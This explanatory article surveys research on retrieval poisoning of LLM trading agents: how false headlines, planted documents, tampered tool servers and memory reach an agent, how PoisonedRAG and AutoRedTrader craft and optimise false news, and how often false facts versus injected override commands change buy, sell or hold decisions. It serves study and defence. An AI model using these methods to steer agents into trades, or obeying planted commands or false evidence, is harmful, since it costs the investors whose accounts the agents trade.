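# Retrieval-poisoned trading agents: how false retrieved information leads to automated financial losses

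## How does a trading agent turn what it retrieves into an order?

A trading agent is a program in which a language model reads market data and text, then issues orders to buy or sell a security or decides to hold. Before each decision, in a step called retrieval, the program fetches material from outside the model (prices, headlines, social-media posts, its own stored notes) and adds it to the model's input. Retrieval poisoning means planting false or altered material where the agent will retrieve it. False reports moved markets before language models traded, as a fake Associated Press tweet did in 2013, but a trading agent can read a false report and place an order with no person involved.

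Such agents reached ordinary investors in 2026. In May, the US retail broker Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents and warned that these may place orders without the customer's input on each one (Robinhood, 2026). In late September, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that the broker was offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. The article cited Robinhood's own count that over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for the earlier, more technical version. It also reported that eToro, Public and Coinbase let users connect agents.

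### The orders an agent can give

If an agent has $1,000 in cash and buys 20 shares at $50 each, its account is long, which means it gains when the price rises and loses when it falls. At $55 the shares are worth $1,100, and selling them closes the position with a profit of $100. The agent can also hold by sending no order.

An agent that expects a share price to fall can sell short, if the broker allows it. It borrows 20 shares, sells them at $50, and must later buy 20 shares to return. It makes $100 if it buys them back at $45, but loses $200 if the price has risen to $60. The potential loss is unlimited because a share price has no upper limit.

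Margin is money that the broker lends for trading. With $1,000 of margin on top of its own $1,000, the account can buy 40 shares instead of 20, and a fall to $45 then costs $200, a fifth of the owner's money rather than a tenth. A stop-loss is an order that sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. A stop-loss at $45 on the original 20 shares keeps the loss to about $100, though the loss can be larger if the price jumps past $45. A take-profit order sells automatically once the price rises to a set level, which locks in a gain.

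### One decision, step by step

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) includes the full prompt of an agent simple enough to follow from end to end. The agent is 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive OpenAI model.

The code first collects the share's opening and latest prices, its trading volume, and a set of technical indicators, which are numbers calculated from past prices and volumes. These include moving averages over 20, 50, 100 and 200 days and the relative strength index, which compares the size of recent gains and losses. The code adds the account's current position, its cash and the largest quantity it may trade. It also collects news as free text.

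Next the code combines all of this with the owner's standing instructions in one block of text. The instructions tell the agent to follow trends, leaning towards buying when the price is above both its 20-day and 50-day averages and towards selling when the price is below both. The agent may hold only one position at a time. The instructions also set either an "aggressive" mode, in which it must take a position whenever the trend is clear, or a "conservative" mode, in which it trades only with high confidence. The rules, indicator readings and headlines all reach the model as words in the same input, where an average computed from exchange data and a rumour scraped from a forum differ in little but wording.

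The model answers with a short record in JSON, a text format of labelled fields that other programs can read. The fields hold an action, a quantity, two exit prices and a few sentences of reasoning. Wang and Saxena write the whole process as a function, here without the subscript that marks the trading day:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

- π, the policy, is the agent as a whole: the model plus its standing instructions.
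- m is the market snapshot, meaning prices, volume and indicators.
- x is the text: news, social media, company fundamentals and any analyst commentary.
- α is the action, one of BUY, SELL or HOLD.
- q is the number of shares, a whole number that may be zero.
- tp and sl are the take-profit and stop-loss prices.

The function has no separate input for where x came from or whether x is true. If a headline names a source, that name is part of x, and whoever wrote the headline also wrote the name.

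*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) places language-model traders in a simulated stock market. One agent's single-line instruction makes it a speculator looking for market inefficiencies. It reads that the share last traded at $29, that the expected dividend is $1.40 a round, that cash earns 5%, and that it owns 10,000 shares. The model divides 1.40 by 0.05 to get a value of $28, finds that the price is slightly higher, and returns an order to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50 or better. This price condition makes it a limit order; a market order trades at once at the best price available. Lopez-Lira also found that these agents follow their instructions even when doing so loses money, and pursue profit only if told to. A run of losses alone will therefore not make such an agent treat what it has read as unreliable.

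The JSON record becomes a trade only when something sends it to a broker. For a connected agent, this is often a tool server, a program that supplies data or performs actions on request. The agent and server usually communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes as an open standard that lets agents connect to outside services and take actions in them. The functions in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* include fetching quotes for up to 20 shares, listing open positions, simulating an order to get warnings in advance, placing an order and cancelling one. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, a connected agent can also read the account's balances and order history, so the connection that carries out trades also supplies part of the input to the next decision. An order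 based on a false headline looks like any other well-formed order and goes to market unless some control stops it, such as the customer approval that Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* lists as on by default.

### Agents that choose their steps, and programs that only score news

In the one-call agent, the model doesn't choose what it reads, but in some other designs it does. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a stress test of trading agents, sorts existing systems into two kinds. In an adaptive agent, such as the open system AI-Trader, the model selects its tools as it goes. It may look up a price, search for posts about the company, look up another price and then place an order. In a procedural agent, such as NoFX or ValueCell, code runs analysis, decision and execution in a fixed sequence.

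FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, the documentation of a project for running agents on real accounts, describes a program that reads the portfolio and buying power and fetches quotes for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index and anything else the account holds. The program then asks the model for orders, which is the model's only part in the process. It puts each order through a risk check, has Robinhood review the ones that pass, and places them only if the deployment allows it.

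In an adaptive agent, a retrieved item can influence what the model retrieves next. A false report about a takeover may lead the model to search for more on the takeover and never retrieve the day's genuine news. In a procedural agent, the same report can distort the model's answer, but it cannot change what the code fetches or make it skip the risk check. These differences follow from the designs, but procedural agents are still vulnerable because their trades come from the model's answer.

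Yan and colleagues point out that both kinds share the same parts: data sources, a model that reasons over a prompt, a memory, and a connection to a broker. The agents in their tests read their holdings from memory files that persist from one session to the next, so a false entry there can keep affecting decisions long after someone planted it.

Wang and Saxena defend the one-call agent by arguing that designs with many calls can take minutes to reach a decision, by which time the news has lost its trading value, and that a retail user who runs an agent across many shares every day needs each decision to cost almost nothing. This argument is reasonable for fast news trading, but it fits less well with what Robinhood now sells. According to Roberts, Robinhood offers a choice of GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, all far newer than GPT-4o-mini, for tasks that include research and overnight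 strategies. Results from the small agent are therefore best read as evidence of how the mechanism works, not of how typical trading agents behave.

Older news-trading programs scored each headline's sentiment from bad to good, then used a rule written by a programmer to turn the scores into trades. Language models were first used to score headlines better. In one of Lopez-Lira's examples, the model is given the news that the insurer Cigna has called off its pursuit of its rival Humana and will buy back its own shares instead, and is asked what this means for Humana. It answers that Humana's price could fall because shareholders can no longer hope for a takeover premium, an inference that a count of positive and negative words would probably miss.

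A false headline could fool a sentiment program too, but the program reduced the headline to one number and applied a fixed rule to it, so the programmer knew in advance the most that any headline could do. In a trading agent, the headline directly affects the action, the quantity and the exit prices. Lopez-Lira remarks that this kind of trading, unlike classic algorithmic trading, has no clear rules or objective function. A language model may also carry out an instruction contained in the text it retrieves, whereas a word-counting program would only score the words.

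### A planted command and a planted falsehood

An attacker who can get a trading agent to read their text can use that text in two ways. Prompt injection plants a false instruction, which the attacker hopes the model will follow instead of its owner's goal. Information injection plants false evidence, an untrue claim about the world that contains no command and leaves the owner's goal unchanged.

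Two hypothetical changes to what Lopez-Lira's speculator reads illustrate this. In the first, someone adds a line telling the agent to forget its strategy and buy at any price. If the model obeys, anyone who compares the order with the instructions can see that it has abandoned its task. In the second, someone instead changes the expected dividend from $1.40 to $2.80. The same division now gives a value of $56, so at a market price of $29 the share looks like a great bargain, and a speculator looking for inefficiencies should buy it. The arithmetic is correct and the agent has followed its strategy, so an auditor who did not know the real dividend would find nothing wrong with the reasoning.

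Wang and Saxena distinguish attacks on the control plane from attacks on the data plane. The control plane holds the agent's instructions, role and tools, and most research on language model security has focused on it. The data plane holds the information to which the agent applies those instructions. An agent with a news-trading policy is instructed to treat news as evidence and act on it, so it can trade on a plausible false report without breaking any of its rules. A defender who searches incoming text for suspicious commands will not catch the report, because it contains none.

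Lopez-Lira found that agents follow instructions very closely, but the instructions in that study came from the operator and defined the agent from the start. A planted command arrives later, among the news, and has to compete with the operator's instructions. The finding therefore doesn't establish that planted commands are a greater threat than false information. Tests would have to compare the two attacks directly.

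The line between injected information and planted commands is less clear in experiments than in the definition. One of the five techniques that Wang and Saxena count as information injection presents a few hand-picked facts and tells the agent to consider nothing else, which is a command in the ordinary sense. Conversely, some of their planted commands try to misuse the agent's tools, although the agent they tested has none, and they attribute the few successes of these commands to wording that happened to read like market news. Each class's total therefore includes some results that fit the other class, though the pure cases are still easy to tell apart.

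### What attack success rate counts

The usual measure of these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attacked decisions that differ from the decision the same agent makes without the attack. Wang and Saxena compute it for each planted text A as

ASR = (1/R) × Σ 1[π(m, x ⊕ A) ≠ π₀]

Here π₀ is the agent's decision on the genuine material alone, x ⊕ A is the genuine text with the planted text added, and the bracket equals 1 if the decision changes and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over R repetitions, ten in their main tests, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. To check that this randomness was not producing false successes, they ran the agent 150 times with nothing planted and the same randomness setting as in the attacks, and the decision never changed.

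A "decision" in this formula is the action and the quantity. Of the 2,730 successful runs in Wang and Saxena's main test, 95.1% changed the action, for example from hold to sell, and the rest changed only the number of shares. Exit prices do not count, so an attack that left a purchase in place but moved its stop-loss from $45 to $20 would score as a failure, however much money the owner later lost. Some of their other tests compare only the action, so percentages from different experiments do not always measure the same thing.

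The rate also depends on what the agent would have done without the planted texts. When Wang and Saxena gave the agent an existing long position, it was already going to sell, and the rate was 0%. They note that this is not evidence that the agent resisted the texts, because a false alarm could only push it to sell.

The rate also doesn't measure whether anyone lost money. In one of their backtests, which replay a strategy on historical prices, repeated false good news pushed the agent to buy during a period when most of the shares happened to rise. Each forced purchase counted as a success for the attacker, but the attacked accounts ended on average $1,309 ahead of the unattacked ones, on $10,000 of the owner's money.

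An agent that ignored every headline would have an attack success rate of 0%, but it would be useless for trading on news. Agents that respond promptly to genuine reports will tend to respond to convincing fakes as well. Wang and Saxena therefore want any safeguard's attack success rate reported alongside its false-positive rate, the share of genuine items or decisions that it wrongly blocks.

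## How does false material reach the agent?

To change a trade, an attacker first has to put false material somewhere the agent reads. The table below lists five entry points, ordered roughly from the least access required to the most. The last column describes the simple designs common in research, but an operator can add stricter checks.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Who controls it | What the agent usually checks |
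|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | An account on a social network or forum | The platform and its users | Whether the post concerns the share |
| Altered copy of a real headline | A site, feed or account from which the agent collects news | Whoever republishes or collects the news | Whether the headline concerns the share |
| Document in a searched collection | Permission to add or edit documents | The collection's owner and contributors | How closely the document resembles the search |
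| Compromised tool server | Control of the server or its replies | The server's operator | Whether the reply has the expected format |
| The agent's own memory | Access to its files, or a way to get false text stored in them | The agent's owner | Usually nothing |

Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who has only a public account, with no knowledge of the agent's model or instructions, no money or broker, and no control over a major news outlet. The attacker's post reaches the agent because the agent's news program scrapes or summarises public channels without checking their accuracy. The program may take only a fixed number of headlines per share each day, so the post may be left out in favour of genuine ones. Wang and Saxena's earlier review of 15 academic trading schemes found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets.

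The attacker must also choose a page that agents visit, which may be easier than it sounds. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open agent systems that run many web searches and write a report. Pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17–23% of the addresses retrieved, and the agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

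An attacker who adds text to such a page doesn't need to guess the exact question a user will ask. Zhang and colleagues tested this by altering the search results sent to agents, without changing any live web pages. Adding as few as 13 words to one page was enough for agents to retrieve the attacker's text in 57–76% of runs on a topic. When the altered search snippet reached the agent, 38–51% of the reports mentioned what the attacker wanted to promote. The topics included investment advice, but these agents wrote reports and placed no orders. A trading agent that researches companies on the open web could depend on a similarly small set of pages.

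An attacker can copy a real headline and change only a figure, a cause or a direction. Some changes, such as swapping a letter for a look-alike character, are invisible to people. The attacker can then post the copy, with the outlet's name still on it, or publish it on a site that the agent's news program scrapes.

A document planted in a collection can do damage for longer than a post that soon drops out of the news. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted documents can persist across queries and sessions. A tool server may supply prices as well as text, so an attacker who hijacks one can falsify the prices that might have exposed a false headline.

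The agent's memory looks like the hardest target. Yan and colleagues tampered with it by editing the agents' position files, which requires access to the owner's system. However, some agents save the news they retrieve, so a false post can enter the memory without the attacker editing any files.

### How similarity search chooses what the agent reads

The one-call agent described earlier receives the day's text, but an agent with a large news archive has to select texts from it because the whole archive won't fit in the model's input. Many systems select texts by their similarity to the agent's query. A program called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The query becomes a vector too, and the search returns the k texts with the closest vectors. Using retrieved text to inform a model's answer is called retrieval-augmented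 generation, or RAG.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text as

S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ))

- Q is the query and Tᵢ is one text in the collection.
- f_Q and f_T are the encoders for queries and texts, which may be the same program.
- Sim measures how similar two vectors are, often by their dot product: multiply the matching numbers and add the results.

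Suppose an agent searches for news about the profits of Acme, an invented company, with k = 5. In this example, each vector has two numbers, which measure how much the text is about Acme and how much it is about profits. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers with no plain meaning. The query's vector is (0.8, 0.6), so a text with the vector (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.98.

| Text | Vector | Score | Among the top five? |
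|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine: quarterly results | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 | Yes |
| Planted: false profit warning | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.94 | Yes |
| Genuine: analyst's note | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.90 | Yes |
| Genuine: article on costs in the industry | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.88 | Yes |
| Genuine: new factory opens | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.82 | Yes |
| Genuine: dividend history | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.72 | No |
| Planted: false report of a fire at a supplier | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.48 | No |

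Without the planted texts, the agent would have read all five genuine items. Instead, the false profit warning ranks second and displaces the dividend history. The exposure rate, the share of retrieved items that the attacker planted, is therefore one in five, or 20%. The report of a fire might have had a stronger effect on the model, but it was not retrieved. The score does not depend on who wrote a text or whether it is true. A planted text that only repeated the query would score 1.00 and rank first, but it would give the agent no reason to sell.

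### Planted text must be both retrieved and persuasive

Zou and colleagues named these two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They tested them on systems that answer factual questions using collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted five texts supporting a wrong answer. Each system retrieved five texts per question. On Natural Questions, a question set answered from Wikipedia, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

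They also tested the conditions separately. Texts that matched the question but contained no falsehood filled all five places and succeeded only 3% of the time. Texts that stated the falsehood, with nothing added to help the search find them, filled about 48% of the places on Natural Questions and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they filled 99% of the places and always succeeded. Matching the search therefore rarely works without a persuasive falsehood, but the search often retrieves a falsehood on the right subject without extra help.

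The 97% figure comes from an extreme case in which nearly everything the model read was false. When Zou and colleagues varied the number of planted texts among the five retrieved on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. The Acme agent, with one planted text in five, is closest to the 48% case. Its rate of wrong trades could differ, however, because a trading decision also depends on prices and the account's existing holdings.

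Later work tested weaker attackers. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one planted text per query. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the PoisonedRAG method under the same restriction, with k = 5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model. It succeeded 34%, 33% and 14% of the time on three sets of questions, for which Zou and colleagues had reported 97%, 99% and 91%. The models differ, so the restriction may not explain the whole drop. The best attack in the same test still reached 82% on two of the three sets with a single planted text.

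In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) argues that tests in which planted texts fill the context show whether a model follows the attacker, not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence. Korn planted one text per question, had a standard system retrieve ten texts, and ran 921 questions through OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The search returned a plainly written falsehood for about 61.5% of questions, and when it did, the attack succeeded 52.1% of the time. The product of these two rates, 32%, is close to the 32.8% success rate over all questions.

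The success rate of planted text depended on both its wording and the system's design. Optimised text, written to be found easily and to discredit the true sources, succeeded 83.0% of the time against the standard system and 45.9% of the time against an agent that chose its own searches. A plain falsehood succeeded only 11.4% of the time against that agent. The most resistant design reduced the optimised text's success rate to 27.0%, but it typically read about 2,600 passages per question. Korn could not tell how much of the protection came from outnumbering the planted text and how much came from better reasoning.

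Searching for more evidence doesn't always help. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested search agents on difficult questions that take several searches to answer. The agents gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time when the researchers put a planted document directly into the search results. When the researchers instead placed one planted document per question among more than 100,000 clean ones, the larger model tested, gpt-oss-120B, gave the attacker's answer 22.9% of the time. If the documents were equally persuasive in both tests, the agent found the planted one for fewer than 30% of the questions. Agents that read a planted document made fewer further searches and reported more confidence in their answers.

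Salesforce used keyword search, which scores documents by the words they share with the query instead of comparing vectors, so the problem affects more than one kind of retrieval. All these systems answered questions that have one correct answer. A trading agent has to weigh mixed evidence, so success rates on those questions may not hold for trades.

### AutoRedTrader's test on a Bitcoin agent

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured both retrieval and changes in a trading agent's decisions. In a simulation of the 60 days from 1 March to 29 April 2023, the agent chose each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin. It searched a pool of news by similarity and stored what it retrieved, along with market data and its own earlier outputs, in a memory it could use for later decisions.

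The attack starts with genuine articles, and a language model makes a small change to each one, such as reversing a trend, altering a figure, naming a different cause, or replacing revenue with a similar measure such as net income. One automated evaluator checks that the new version stays close in meaning to the original, and another estimates how easily a detector would identify it as misinformation. If an article fails, the program rewrites it in a journalistic or academic style and tests it again. Articles that pass are added to the news pool alongside the genuine ones, and more are added every day.

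AutoRedTrader then learns from its victim. It compares the agent's decisions with those of a clean run and counts how often each kind of change has altered a decision. The weight given to a kind of change in the next round is

w = 1 + αh

where h is its count of past successes and α sets how strongly they matter. With α = 1, a kind that has worked three times is four times as likely to be chosen as one that has never worked.

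The remaining component adds text to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, instead of tampering with the news. The added text encourages one of five human biases, among them overconfidence, excessive fear of losses and following the crowd. The component favours overconfidence when the agent has been making money and fear of losses when the agent has been losing it.

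Liu and colleagues compared their attack with three existing methods that they adapted to financial news: LIFE, which prompts models to write fake news; Pliny, a general prompt for getting past a model's safeguards; and AutoRedTeamer, a general tool for attacking language models. They also tested their attack on an agent that received extra evidence from past prices. The counts of changed decisions in this table are calculated from the percentages.

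| Run | Exposure rate | Attack success rate | Changed decisions, of 60 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | – | – | – | +23.50% |
| LIFE | 73.00% | 15.00% | 9 | +39.86% |
| Pliny | 35.00% | 16.67% | 10 | +52.73% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 43.67% | 21.67% | 13 | +44.18% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69.00% | 26.67% | 16 | +22.27% |
| AutoRedTrader, with price history | 41.66% | 18.33% | 11 | +32.26% |

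The agent retrieved slightly more of LIFE's texts than AutoRedTrader's, but LIFE changed far fewer decisions. Liu and colleagues conclude that false news must be relevant to the agent's decision, as well as retrieved, to change it. Although 69% of what the agent retrieved was planted, it still made its original decision on 44 of the 60 days, possibly because a lightly edited article still contains much true information.

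### How much can 60 decisions show?

The difference between 26.67% and 15% is seven decisions. If each day counts as an independent trial, a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in LIFE's favour to 26 in AutoRedTrader's, so chance could explain it. The interval is only a rough guide because the days are not independent. One changed decision alters the agent's position and memory, which may change later decisions without further action by the attacker.

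The study also reports only one clean run, with no check like Wang and Saxena's for changes caused by the model's randomness. If two clean runs would have differed on, say, four days, the attack did not cause all 16 changes.

The conclusion that retrieval alone is not enough for an attack to succeed doesn't depend on these seven decisions. Zou and colleagues had already shown it much more clearly with texts that filled every retrieved place but succeeded only 3% of the time. The ranking of the four attacks on trading is much less certain.

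The 26.67% rate is for an attack that rewrote the agent's system prompt and used feedback from its private decisions and returns. Someone with only a public account could not rewrite the prompt and would not normally see that feedback. The attack changed 14 decisions (23.33%) without the prompt rewriting and 13 without the feedback. Liu and colleagues did not report a run with both removed, which would have been closer to what someone with only a public account could do. That person would also need to keep supplying enough false articles to make up well over half of what the agent retrieved.

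They also removed the other components one at a time. The attack changed 13 decisions without the small financial edits, and 11 when either the filtering or the rewriting was removed. Every removal lowered the count, which is some evidence that the parts help, but differences of two to five decisions are too small to show which part matters most.

### Does price history protect the agent?

The safeguard that Liu and colleagues tested gives the agent a short summary of market evidence before it acts. A program uses recent prices, such as those from the last 30 trading days, to calculate returns, volatility, the largest recent fall, how far short-term and long-term trends diverge, and whether prices look abnormal. It also finds earlier periods that resemble the present one and summarises what happened next. The agent can then check whether a gloomy headline fits recent price movements. The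 summary uses only data from before the decision.

This is a sensible idea. Exposure fell from 69% to 41.66%, and changed decisions fell from 16 to 11, though a difference of five decisions in 60 could again be due to chance. It is also unclear why exposure fell. Liu and colleagues describe the summary as reaching the agent before it chooses an action, but they don't explain how it would stop the search from returning planted articles. If their count of retrieved items included the price evidence, the exposure rate would fall even if the agent retrieved as many false articles as before.

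The more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues report no run with clean material and the safeguard switched on, although price history can change an agent's decisions even when all its news is genuine. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, put the same questions to a system with clean and with poisoned material, each with and without a defence. They found that defences can prevent some attacks but introduce the attacker's answer in other cases, which is not visible from the attack success rate alone. The Bitcoin study has only three of these four runs, so readers cannot separate protection against false news from the ordinary effect of giving the agent more price data.

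With this kind of safeguard, an agent that relied too heavily on price history would also discount true reports. Genuine news often matters because it isn't yet in the price, so a true report of a sudden bankruptcy could conflict with the last 30 days of prices as much as a false one.

### Changed decisions did not reliably lose money

The agent earned a higher return under three of the four attacks than in the clean run. Its return under Pliny was 52.73%, more than twice the clean run's 23.50%. Only its return under AutoRedTrader was lower, at 22.27%, or $123 less on a $10,000 account. Liu and colleagues treat this drop as supporting evidence that the attack can harm trading results, though they acknowledge that returns are very sensitive to individual trades.

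A gap this small over a single 60-day period is very weak evidence of harm, especially alongside three much larger gains. The number of changed decisions did not predict the return. The version without rewriting changed 11 decisions and led to the lowest return in the study, 21.64%, while AutoRedTeamer changed 13 and the agent made 44.18%. AutoRedTrader chooses edits based on whether they change the agent's decisions, not whether they make those decisions worse.

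## What makes the agent act on a false report?

The Bitcoin test covered only 60 decisions on one asset, which is too few to show which features of a false report change a trade. Wang and Saxena collected about 10,000 decisions, most of them from their one-call GPT-4o-mini agent, and varied both the planted claim and its wording. Their attacker again has only a public account.

The agent traded 15 US stocks, from Apple and Microsoft to smaller companies such as Lumentum. In the main test, it held no shares and read real prices, indicators and ordinary news. When no false report was planted, it chose "hold" for ten stocks and "buy" for the other five.

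Wang and Saxena then planted 25 false reports and 20 commands, one at a time, and ran each ten times on every stock, for a total of 3,750 runs with false reports and 3,000 with commands. A second test, on the next trading day, imitated 22 kinds of market event with three runs per stock, which added 990 runs. Smaller tests varied the wording, the company named in the report and the agent's settings.

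The 150 control runs described earlier rule out the model's randomness as the cause of the changes, but the number of runs makes the study look larger than it is. Each of the two main tests covers a single trading day, and ten runs of the same text on the same stock are close to duplicates. Wang and Saxena sensibly count stocks instead of runs when they calculate a confidence interval. For a text that worked on all 15 stocks, their 95% interval is 78% to 100%.

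### False information changed more decisions than commands did

| Planted text | What it contains | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | One concrete event, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Fake indicator panel | Invented technical readings | 64.8% |
| Fake agreement | The same conclusion from several supposed sources | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | A few chosen facts, with an instruction to use only those | 52.5% |
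| Vague sentiment | A claim that opinion of the stock has shifted | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | | **61.7%** |
| Command claiming authority | A false claim to a role that the agent should obey | 22.8% |
| Command replacing instructions | An order to drop the current task | 16.9% |
| Command lifting limits | An order to ignore trading rules | 8.9% |
| Command misusing tools | An order to call a tool | 6.7% |
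| **All commands** | | **13.8%** |

The overlap between the two classes does not explain the gap. Excluding the tool commands, because there were no tools to misuse, raises the rate for commands to 16.2%. Excluding the selected-evidence texts raises the average for false information to 64%, still nearly four times the rate for commands.

The study has no control with harmless added text, and an agent might change its decision simply because it has one more item to read. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran this kind of control on small language models that read news and estimate the probability of real events. They gave each system five balanced articles per question. In one system, these articles alone moved 30% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above it, and 17% of those that had been above 50% to below it. Lu and Zhang subtracted such shifts when measuring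 the effect of their false articles.

Wang and Saxena acknowledge this gap, and the results for commands partly fill it. On Apple, Micron, SanDisk and Lumentum, commands changed none of the 200 decisions per stock, while false information changed 74% of the decisions on Apple and 40% on each of the other three. Adding text was clearly not enough to change the decisions on those stocks. On Amazon and Nebius, commands changed more than half of the decisions. Those decisions may have been so close that almost any added text could change them, so the high rates for false information on these two stocks (87% and 81%) deserve less weight.

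An attacker who worked harder on the commands could probably narrow the gap between plain falsehoods and plain commands on the trading agent. The 13.8% comes from commands that Wang and Saxena wrote once, in the familiar style of telling a model to ignore its instructions, and did not refine. They think the result means that trading agents resist commands, arguing that a policy with a fixed goal won't discard that goal because a stray line says to. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) also reports rates that other researchers measured on general-purpose models and agents. Commands hidden in retrieved material succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of cases against three frontier models from early 2026. Adaptive attacks, which refine their wording through repeated attempts, reached 63.3% against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

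### Some false events worked much better than others

Two false facts changed the agent's decision on every stock in every run: the arrest of the chief executive, and the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. The other three changed it about 65% of the time on average, a figure calculated from the published mean. That is no higher than the rate for the fake indicator panels, so false facts lead in the table only because of the first two.

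The second test's 22 events fall into seven categories. Each lowest or highest figure below is one event's average over all 15 stocks.

| Category | Events | Average rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 4 | 67% | Investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 29% | Rumour of export controls, 87% |
| Governance, insiders and short sellers | 4 | 64% | Finance chief's sudden exit, 44% | Executive buying shares, 78% |
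| Corporate actions | 5 | 58% | Government moves to block a merger, 40% | Friendly takeover rumour, 78% |
| Market structure and options | 2 | 54% | Expected squeeze on options dealers, 36% | Unusual buying of options that gain if the price rises, 73% |
| The economy | 1 | 49% | Surprise inflation figure, 49% | – |
| Earnings and analysts | 4 | 46% | Earnings below forecast, 22% | Earnings above forecast, 71% |
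| Vague narrative | 2 | 26% | Negative, 22% | Positive, 29% |

Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent gives the most weight to clear-cut outcomes decided by a regulator or auditor, and the least to slow shifts of mood. The low scores for both vague narratives support this, but the ranking of the other categories is less reliable. The regulatory events alone range from 29% to 87%, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst categories, and the figure for the economy comes from only one event.

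Good news also changed decisions more often than bad news in every matched pair. Reports of earnings above forecast changed 71% of decisions, compared with only 22% for earnings below forecast. Reports of a share buyback changed 67%, compared with 42% for a dividend cut. An agent with no shares can buy in response to good news, but bad news often doesn't change what it does. A category with more good news would therefore rank higher, regardless of how much the agent trusted regulators.

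The type of event also affected whether the attacker got the trade they wanted. Of the 543 decisions that changed in the second test, 474 (87%) changed to the action the attacker intended. In most of the others, bad news made the agent drop a planned purchase without selling, which still helps an attacker who wants the price to fall. After vague narratives, only 52% of the changes were to the intended action.

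### The agent's plan decides which lies can change it

A fake indicator panel changed 91% of the agent's decisions to hold and 12% of its decisions to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that invented readings can give the agent a reason to trade when it had none, but cannot overturn a purchase that the real indicators already support.

A simpler explanation is that the panels are bullish, meaning that they favour buying. An agent that already plans to buy will go ahead after reading another reason to buy, which counts as a failed attack in the test. The 12% therefore doesn't show that the agent resisted anything. A fair test of resistance would show a bearish panel to an agent that plans to buy, but Wang and Saxena don't report one. False facts, whose strongest examples were plainly bad news, show the opposite pattern, changing 69% of planned holds and every planned purchase.

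The rates for single stocks fit the simpler explanation. The agent planned to buy Micron, SanDisk and Lumentum, and the rate for each was exactly 40%. This would happen if ten of the 25 false reports always worked and the other 15 never did, perhaps because only the ten argued against buying.

Some of the changes from hold to sell may also have had no effect on an account. The agent's instructions describe a sale as a way to close a position, but the agent owned nothing in the main test. When a report of an arrest changed a hold to a sell, the order could have opened a short position if the broker allowed short selling, or the broker could have rejected it. Both outcomes count as full successes in the attack success rate.

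Wang and Saxena also ran ten false events on five stocks with the agent in each of its three trading modes. The average success rate fell from 70% in aggressive mode to 55% in medium and 28% in conservative. In conservative mode, the rate was 0% on the three stocks that the agent planned to hold (Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia) and 70% on the two that it planned to buy (Tesla and Amazon). Tesla's rate was lower in aggressive mode, at 50%, than in conservative mode. A cautious setting raises the standard for entering a trade, so it blocks false reasons to buy, but it doesn't block false reasons to cancel a purchase because both lead the agent not to trade.

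In the main test, on a different date, the agent had planned to hold Tesla and Amazon, so its vulnerability to false reports about a given stock can change from day to day as prices move. Wang and Saxena also conclude that the choice of stock affects the attack's success more than the choice of falsehood. Success rates for single stocks ran from 34% on Microsoft to 87% on Amazon, and averaged 68% for stocks the agent planned to hold and 48% for those it planned to buy. But each stock had only one plan on that day, so the test cannot separate the effect of the company from the effect of the plan. The plan is not the whole explanation, because the agent also planned to hold Microsoft, which had the lowest rate.

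What the agent owns also matters. The false report of an SEC investigation changed only 29% of decisions in the second test. In a separate experiment, Wang and Saxena gave a similar report to three newer models that each held 300 shares. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of the runs, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every run, nearly always the whole position. The two experiments used different models and instructions, so their results are not directly comparable, but bad news plausibly has more effect on an agent with something to sell.

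### Credibility cues: a source and a sense of urgency

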